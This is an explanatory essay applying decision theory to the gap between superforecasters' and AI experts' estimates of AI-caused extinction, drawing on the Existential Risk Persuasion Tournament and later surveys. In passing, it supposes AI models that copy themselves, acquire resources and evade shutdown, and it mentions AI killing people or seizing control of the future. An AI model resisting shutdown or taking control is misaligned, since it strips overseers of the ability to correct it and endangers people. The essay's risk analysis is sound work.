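# Five decision rules applied to the gap between superforecaster and expert estimates of AI extinction risk

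## The problem: one limit and two estimates

A regulator must decide whether to allow work on more advanced artificial intelligence. The regulator will accept at most a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median estimate of that chance is 0.38% (about 1 in 263) among superforecasters and 3% (about 1 in 33) among experts. The work passes the regulator's test on the superforecasters' estimate, which is less than half the limit, but fails on the experts' estimate, which is three times the limit.

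The regulator is invented, but the estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters, known as superforecasters, spent four months debating the probability of various threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, gives the final median estimates of AI extinction risk as 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according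 to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Decision theorists study how to choose under uncertainty, and they have more than one answer to what the regulator should conclude from these two numbers.

A tolerance limit, such as the regulator's 1%, is the highest probability of a harm, over a stated period, at which an activity may go ahead. The period matters as much as the percentage. A limit of 1% a year from 2022 to 2100 would allow a total chance of about 54%, far more than a limit of 1% for the whole period. The 1% here is a round figure for illustration, though Karger uses similar ones when he speaks of policies to bring risks "under 1% or under 5%".

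He makes that remark while explaining when a disagreement between forecasters matters. The ratio between the estimates matters to someone who multiplies probability by damage. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', so the expected damage is also about eight times as large. Someone with a limit needs to know which side of it each estimate falls on. Both estimates would be under a limit of 5% and over a limit of 0.1%. The gap is a problem for this regulator because the 1% limit lies between the two estimates.

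### Who the two groups are

A superforecaster is a forecaster chosen for an accurate record on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. According to Karger, that work showed that ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts in some fields, and perhaps more accurately. Unlike most people who assign probabilities to world events, superforecasters have had their accuracy measured.

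It is unclear whether that record extends to the extinction question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers' own introduction to the results, credits superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons", whereas the extinction question runs for almost eight decades. Karger himself notes that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Forecasters can practise telling a 60% event from a 70% event and be scored on it, but telling 0.38% from 3% may be a different skill, and there is very little research on whether anyone has it.

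The tournament's domain experts were participants whom the organisers recruited for their knowledge of the risk in question, here AI. Karger's main reason why one might defer to them is that AI may be changing so fast that only people close to it can see where it is heading, in which case a good forecasting record from calmer times and other topics may matter little. This reason applies only if the experts are close to the technology, and some participants doubted that they were. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so his account is weak evidence about the group, but it is a reason not to assume that "expert" means someone who builds AI systems.

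Scoring both groups' forecasts could help settle the disagreement. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, does this for the 38 short-run questions whose answers are now known. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts (each expert judged on their own field) were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks, but the superforecasters did so by more: they gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, against the experts' 24.6%. This result gives little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk, because across participants, short-run accuracy had a correlation close to zero with beliefs about long-run risk.

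### Why the regulator cannot wait for the answer

A regulator who waits would learn little about which estimate is more accurate. The probability that humanity survives to 2100 is 97% on the experts' estimate and 99.62% on the superforecasters'. An observer who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would therefore be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' estimate after nearly eighty years of survival. Extinction would be far stronger evidence, favouring the experts' estimate by about eight to one, but it would come too late for the regulator to use.

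Earlier signs might do better, and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for them in a follow-up project. It asked 22 people, one group concerned about AI and one sceptical, to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their beliefs most. The questions concerned existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, and the two groups started roughly 25 percentage points apart, much further than the tournament medians. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's summary that the best single question could be expected to close about one of those points. He thinks the participants understood each other's arguments well after 50 to 100 hours of work, and sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

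A dramatic event before 2100 might still change people's minds. Even the sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%, so a regulator who has to decide now cannot rely on it.

The regulator therefore has to consider both estimates when deciding how to act. The set of probabilities that a decision-maker takes seriously is the admissible range, which here runs from 0.38% to 3%. Karger argues against assuming that the true probability must lie inside this range, since selection may have distorted both groups. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, which would leave the remaining superforecasters more worried than superforecasters at large.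 Some of the most worried experts, meanwhile, may have been too busy working on the dangers to join. The range depends on whose estimates the regulator chooses to consider.

### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

The regulator faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is risk, which is uncertainty about the outcome given a probability. A gambler faces risk at a fair roulette wheel, and the regulator would still face it if everybody agreed that the probability of extinction was 3%. The second is uncertainty about which probability is right, which decision theorists, following Daniel Ellsberg, call ambiguity.

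Ellsberg used an imaginary urn to show that the difference affects how people choose. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) sets out the standard version. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. The player chooses between bets on the colour of a single ball drawn from the urn.

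| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each choice makes sense on its own, because both times people choose the bet whose odds they know. Red has a chance of exactly one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. "Black or yellow" has a chance of exactly two thirds, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be anything from one third to one.

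No single probability of black can justify both choices. A player who prefers red to black must think black is less likely than red, which puts its probability below one third. Both combined bets pay $100 on yellow, so a player who prefers "black or yellow" must think black is more likely than red, which puts its probability above one third. A dislike of gambling does not explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing and the bets can differ only in the chance of winning.

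This was an attack on the leading theory of the day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had a definite probability for every event and picked the option with the best average result. Savage meant the axioms as standards that a reasonable person would want to meet. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) replied that in cases like the urn many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform". He had put such bets to some of the best-known theorists of the time. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu chose as the axioms require. Others, including Savage himself, broke the axioms, saw that they had, and stuck to their choices. A minority had the opposite preference, for the unknown odds, which also breaks the axioms.

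Not everyone thinks that ambiguity should change what a person does. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk, where a calculation or a frequency supplies the probability, from unmeasurable uncertainty, where nothing does. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that this differs from the distinction between risk and ambiguity, which writers often trace to him. Knight thought that people facing a one-off event would form an estimate anyway and act on it as they would on any other probability. A follower of Knight on this point would tell the regulator to settle on a number and act on it. Someone who sides with the stubborn choosers at Ellsberg's urn would say that settling on one number discards what the regulator knows about how poorly founded it is.

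The two medians fit Ellsberg's idea of ambiguity quite closely. He described it as depending on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information", and the two groups in the tournament disagreed. If anything, the regulator's position is worse than that of the gambler drawing from Ellsberg's urn. The urn's contents guarantee that the chance of drawing black is between zero and two thirds, but nothing comparable guarantees that the risk of extinction from AI is between 0.38% and 3%. Anyone could also find the exact chance of black by counting the balls, and the regulator has no equivalent check.

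### Five ways to decide

Karger advises people who use the tournament's numbers to run their analysis with each group's estimate and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, they need not worry about whom to trust. If it does, they should be uncertain, and perhaps ask how confident they can be in the result. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, mentions a study by Matt Clancy of whether the returns to science are good, in which the choice between the two groups made a very large difference to the results.

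The advice is sensible for a researcher, who can publish both answers. It leaves the regulator stuck, because stepping back from the decision means, for the time being, either letting the work continue or stopping it. The regulator needs a decision rule, a procedure that turns probabilities (or a range of them) and payoffs into a choice or a shortlist. Five are in common use or close to it. All of them work with expected payoffs, meaning the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. In plain words, they come to this:

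- Under expected utility, the regulator combines the two estimates into one probability and takes the option with the best expected payoff at that probability.
- With maxmin, the regulator finds the worst expected payoff that each option could have anywhere in the admissible range, and takes the option for which that worst figure is best.
- Alpha-maxmin has the regulator score each option on a blend of its worst and best expected payoffs, where a number called alpha fixes how much weight the worst one gets.
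- A regulator using minimax regret works out how far each option could fall short of the best available choice, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- Interval dominance lets the regulator reject an option only if its best expected payoff is below another option's worst, so that more than one option may be left at the end.

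## What the tournaments and surveys found

The regulator's two estimates are medians from a single exercise in 2022. Researchers have since asked other groups similar-sounding questions and received very different answers. One group of sceptics gave 0.12%, while the median answer from an audience at Harvard was between 40% and 60%. Some of the variation is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the researchers asked about different events over different periods and chose their respondents differently.

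### The tournament's question

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while the others studied nuclear weapons, biological threats, the climate or long-run risk in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction, so the experts' 3% is the median of 29 answers.

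Participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that draws on the results, describes the procedure. Each participant first made forecasts alone, then joined an online team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions. Some questions could not be settled until 2100, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022.

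| AI extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The two groups' estimates were much closer, in relative terms, for 2100 than for the earlier dates. If each column were one person's forecast, the superforecaster would place over 90% of the century's risk after 2050, and the expert would place more than a third of it before then. So the groups seem to have disagreed about when the danger would come as well as how large it was. The date also matters to anyone who sets a limit on acceptable risk. A regulator who accepted a 1% risk up to 2030 could let the work go ahead on either estimate, because even the experts' figure for that date is only 1 in 5,000.

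The institute's summary of the teams' main written arguments centres on two disputes. The first was whether AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would exist in time. Sceptics cited the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI, while their opponents cited recent progress, which had been faster than predicted. The second was whether AI could plausibly kill everyone. Sceptics said the logistics would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing millions of people in remote places. Their opponents listed possible means, such as biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. The point about remote populations counts against extinction in particular, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to kill billions of people or take control of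 the future from the survivors.

Despite the gap, both groups put AI first when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, on reducing existential risk. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, where the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk by the end of the tournament. A forecaster can, without contradiction, think that a risk is small and that the world spends too little on it.

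### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two medians. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' answers, apart from two very low ones, range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts seven answers of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, so these people were probably rounding.

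The regulator's admissible range therefore runs between the two groups' medians and leaves out many individual estimates. Half the superforecasters were at or below its lower end, and half the AI experts were at or above its upper end. A range that included every participant's answer would run from zero to near certainty.

Medians limit the harm from careless answers. Some participants complained afterwards that others had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A few such answers hardly move a median, whereas a single extreme answer can move an average a long way.

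The medians are less exact than two significant figures suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports the tournament medians for just the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who later completed a follow-up survey, which are 0.225% for the superforecasters and 2% for the experts. Leaving out ten superforecasters thus cut that group's median by about 40%. The superforecasters' median is still below the regulator's 1% limit and the experts' is still above it, so the problem remains, but no conclusion should depend on the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.3%.

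### Why debate did not close the gap

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite the prizes for good arguments. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were sifting evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

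This evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it. Someone who believes the danger lies in AI systems still decades away would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. That belief is less able to explain why someone would overestimate how worried other people are, but this error shows only that the person misread opinion, and they may still have judged the risk correctly.

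Participants gave more mundane reasons for the failure to agree in their comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, forgetting the subject in the meantime, and never connecting with teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls instead of comment threads and wondered how much better the forecasts would have been. If these problems caused most of the failure, a smaller group with more time for a single question should have come closer to agreement.

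The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project with 22 people, which ran in April and May 2023, came close to meeting those conditions. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The gap is almost 20 percentage points, somewhat less than the 25 or so that Karger mentioned. Long discussion left most of this gap in place, so poor conditions for debate are unlikely to be the main reason the tournament's groups kept disagreeing.

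The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the 20% and the 0.12% are a poor measure of how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. If it had picked 22 experts and superforecasters at random, the two figures would almost certainly have been closer. The figures also cover more than extinction, since an existential catastrophe could leave many people alive but with no prospect of recovery.

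### Catastrophes that leave most people alive

Tournament participants also estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

The institute asked about this event again between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel, introduced in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the event as a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This definition is close enough to the tournament's wording to allow a comparison. The overall medians for 2026 come from the Greek news site Insider.gr,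 citing a Bloomberg article.

| AI kills over 10% of humanity by | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2022 | AI experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 12% | 5% |

The institute's summary gives the experts' median estimates as 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The 5% in the news report lies between these, as an overall estimate should, which is some reason to trust it.

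On these figures, the experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half while the superforecasters' barely moved, so the ratio between them shrank from nearly six to about two. The fall in the experts' estimate could be entirely due to a change in who was answering, so it does not show that experts became less worried. The 2022 figure comes from 30 AI experts who had signed up for a months-long tournament about human extinction, while the 2026 figure comes from a different panel that answers regular surveys on many aspects of AI.

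The most surprising entry is the superforecasters' figure for 2030, which is still small at 0.1% but rose tenfold, even though the later panel's forecast covered only about four and a half years, compared with eight for the tournament's participants. The rise looks like a response to events, but the caution about comparing panels also applies here.

All four estimates for 2100 are above 1%. If the regulator's 1% limit applied to the death of a tenth of humanity, the work would fail whichever group the regulator believed. The two groups fall on opposite sides of the limit only because the regulator set it for extinction.

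For smaller disasters, the order of the groups reverses. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore do not seem to think that AI is safe in general, but they disagree with the experts about whether it could cause disasters on the largest scale.

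The word "catastrophe" can cover any of these events, which makes headlines hard to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Experts on the 2026 panel gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 to an event that required more than 800 million deaths. The two estimates are compatible because the study counted much smaller outcomes, such as a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

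### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks about a different event that is also broader than extinction. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the same question to 241 AI models.

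The question differs from the tournament's in two ways that push estimates up. It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over their affairs, and it sets no deadline. A researcher who expected AI to take over in 2150 would count that here, but not in a forecast that ended in 2100.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the same question. The median doubled from 5%, but the mean rose by only about two points, so the survey supports a modest rise in concern, much less than a doubling. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If about one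 in fifty had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

Unlike the tournament, these surveys included no superforecasters, so they can't be used to measure the gap between superforecasters and experts. They can suggest that researchers at large are at least as worried as the tournament's 29 AI experts, after allowing for the broader event.

### Who chose to answer

People choose whether to join a tournament or answer a survey, and those who do may be more worried than those who don't. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meet-up of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the movement's members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that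 the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That would make them more willing than their colleagues to believe in extinction this century.

None of this shows that the experts' estimate is too high. Some of them may have joined the movement because they had already studied the risk and found it serious, in which case the link reflects knowledge as much as bias. The organisers screened applicants for expertise, but they warn in an appendix that those who signed up may not represent experts in their fields. The 3% figure is the median for this set of experts, and another set might well have given a different one.

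The superforecasters' estimate isn't a neutral baseline either, because other people who practise forecasting have given higher figures. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 1.9% in the comparison that the Forecasting Research Institute published with its results. That is five times the superforecasters' median and above the regulator's limit.

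AI Impacts' surveys draw on a much larger pool, but most of the people invited do not reply. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment come to about 760 people, or 4% of the addresses. We can conclude that half of all AI researchers hold that view only if we assume that those who did not reply resemble those who did.

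AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers complaints of this kind. In it, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have made the method seem less robust than it is, and accepts that a terse write-up of the 2022 round may be partly to blame. In the survey's favour, it asks about many things besides extinction, including when AI will reach various milestones, so researchers with no fear of AI have reasons to reply too. But the researchers who run it think that it under-represents those at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys of this kind may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect powerful AI soon might give higher estimates of the danger, or they might be enthusiasts who give lower ones.

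A survey at Harvard gives some idea of how large the effect of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of AI Impacts' question to people attending an event on AI risk, before it began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, against 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper names the self-selected audience as one likely reason. Selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the Harvard survey also changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead of a free answer, and took place more than two years later. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also a much more extreme case of selection than researchers who publish conference papers.

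Even a representative sample's risk estimates would not show what worries researchers most. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, because a researcher can give a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something else day to day.

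### How the question was put

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. Alongside the tournament, the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, with some very unlikely events as examples, it was about 1 in 15 million. The first figure is about 750,000 times the second.

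Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. People who are unsure of a number drift towards whatever numbers are in front of them. A percentage scale draws attention to whole numbers between 1 and 99, and most people rarely use it for anything less likely than 1%. Odds allow much smaller numbers, but the examples of rare events may also have pulled the answers down. The organisers changed the format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which had more effect. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people really believe.

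In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a critic asked whether high estimates of AI risk might result from anchoring. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed but said that an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still be enormous.

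A much smaller effect would matter for the regulator. The 1% limit is a third of the experts' median and 2.6 times the superforecasters' median. Nobody ran the odds-and-percentages test on either group, so an effect large enough to move either median to the limit remains possible.

The tournament's materials may also have anchored the forecasts. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts ended up at 3%, while the superforecasters, who had the same list, ended up at 0.38%. Anchoring could explain the gap only if the experts were much more suggestible than the superforecasters. They may have been, but it is at least as likely that they found the earlier estimates more convincing or already held similar views.

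The wording of a question affects experts' estimates too. In the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, researchers estimated when there would be an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2042. When the question was about being able to automate every occupation, the typical answer was 2098. The two questions describe much the same situation, yet the answers are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why.

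Reporting can also distort results by presenting an answer to one question as an answer to another. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented one result from its expert panel as a 23% probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. The experts had been predicting what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of that progress. The institute corrected the wording after criticism. The mistake concerned the speed of progress and did not affect the 2026 forecasts of catastrophe.

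### Which figures measure the same event

The table sets the main results side by side. Where it gives two medians, the superforecasters' or sceptics' figure comes first.

| Event | Exercise | Who answered | Median | Other figures for the same event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (population below 5,000) by 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | 0.38%; 3% | None here: this is the base case |
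| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 30 AI experts | 2.13%; 12% | 2026 panel |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | Superforecasters, AI experts | 2.4%; 5% | Tournament's second question |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics, 11 concerned | 0.12%; 20% (group forecasts) | None here |
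| Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no deadline | AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | AI Impacts, 2024 |
| Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no deadline | AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | 10% | AI Impacts, 2023 |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Expert panel, 2026 | Superforecasters, AI experts | 70%; 62% | None here |

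The tournament was the only exercise in which both superforecasters and AI experts answered the regulator's question about extinction by a fixed date, which is the main reason for using 0.38% to 3% as the base case. Both groups answered an identically worded question in the same months and with the same background reading, so the gap between them cannot come from a difference in the event or the date. Taking a lower figure from one exercise and a higher one from another would mix disagreement about AI with differences in what the researchers asked.

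The tournament forecasts may be out of date, because they closed a month before the release of ChatGPT and AI has advanced enormously since. The 2026 panel allows a rough check on how much this matters. In the tournament, the median estimate for extinction was about 18% of the median for the death of a tenth of humanity among superforecasters, and 25% among experts. If those shares still held, the 2026 medians for the death of a tenth of humanity, 2.4% for superforecasters and 5% for experts, would imply extinction estimates of about 0.43% and 1.25%.

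That calculation is crude because it applies ratios from one set of people to another, and faster progress may have changed how likely people think it is that a catastrophe would end in extinction. It does suggest that newer figures might narrow the regulator's range without removing the difficulty, since 0.43% and 1.25% are still on opposite sides of the 1% limit. But the experts' figure would exceed that limit by only a quarter, so a slightly more lenient regulator would find both groups' figures within the limit.

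## Candidate limits and the model used to compare the rules

The regulator's 1% is only a round number, so this section compares it with limits that others have set or proposed. Safety regulators have published limits on the risk of death since the 1980s, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. The economist Charles Jones calculated how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. The limit could be less than one in a million or more than 90%, depending on whose figure the regulator adopted and on which assumptions.

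### Limits in industrial safety

The best-known limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions. They apply to one person's chance of dying in a year. HSE considers a risk above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for workers, except in unusual occupations. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear the risk for the sake of society at large. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for anyone.

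Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. In British law this means a firm must keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be far out of proportion to the safety gained. A factory whose workers face a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year is within the upper limit but may still be breaking the law. The invented regulator's limit is simpler, because any activity below it may go ahead.

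HSE developed this approach for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". He also thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. According to HSE, using the word "tolerable" for industrial risk was new at the time. HSE later applied the approach to other industries.

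Nuclear engineers also set goals for the plant itself. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, set a target of no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of severe damage to a reactor's core at existing plants, and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. Russell cites much stricter figures. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he puts the permitted risk of failure at European plants below 1 in 10 million a year. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell's example was a 1 in a million chance of a meltdown. The figures may differ partly because they refer to different events, since a damaged core doesn't necessarily release much radioactivity outside the plant.

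### One person's death and everyone's

None of HSE's three figures is a limit on extinction. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year. If they work at separate sites and their accidents are unrelated, about one of them dies in a typical year. If they all live below a dam that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year, nobody dies in nearly every year, but a burst kills them all. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk treats them alike.

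In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lead to stricter limits. There are good reasons to feel this way. Each person's chance of dying doesn't reflect that extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild or learn from the mistake, and would prevent the births of all future generations.

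HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, and regards the risk as intolerable if the probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE does not propose this extrapolation, and a rule for industrial accidents may be a poor guide to a harm 160 million times larger. Still, anyone who applies the limit of 1 in 10,000 to extinction is choosing the more lenient of HSE's two precedents.

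HSE's upper limit for the public is a closer match for extinction risk than its upper limit for workers, because workers are paid and can leave their jobs, whereas nobody could opt out of extinction.

### Russell's limit for extinction

Russell's proposal avoids the problem of individual risk because it is about extinction itself. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He said humanity would accept as reasonable a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". His benchmark was the background risk from asteroids and similar threats.

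He reached a similar number in a different way in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, he argued, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

Neither argument strongly supports the exact figure. People live with asteroid risk partly because they can do little about it, and asteroids bring no benefits to weigh against the danger. The comparison with a meltdown is a good reason for a stricter limit on extinction risk, but it doesn't establish how much stricter. Extinction would kill far more than a hundred times as many people as a meltdown, so the same reasoning could support a limit well below 1 in a billion.

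Russell has also given very different figures for how far AI exceeds his limit. He told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but Mint reports a multiple of 10 to 50 million. The difference may arise because only the first range compares two yearly risks. Some heads of AI companies put the risk of catastrophe at about 10%, without a date. Dividing 10% by Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million gives 10 million. If the 10% is instead the total risk up to 2100, spread evenly, it comes to about 0.135% a year, or 135,000 times the limit.

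### From yearly limits to 2100

To compare these limits with the tournament's estimates, the regulator has to put them all over the same period. If the risk is *r* in every year, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r*. The chance of surviving all 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself 78 times, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)^78.

Running the formula backwards turns a total risk *p* into a yearly one: *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/78).

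| Figure | Harm | Risk per year | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE upper limit, workers | One person's death | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% |
| AI experts' estimate | Extinction | 39 in 100,000 | 3% |
| The regulator's limit | Extinction | 13 in 100,000 | 1% |
| HSE upper limit, public | One person's death | 1 in 10,000 | 0.78% |
| Superforecasters' estimate | Extinction | 4.9 in 100,000 | 0.38% |
| HSE broadly acceptable level | One person's death | 1 in a million | 0.0078% |
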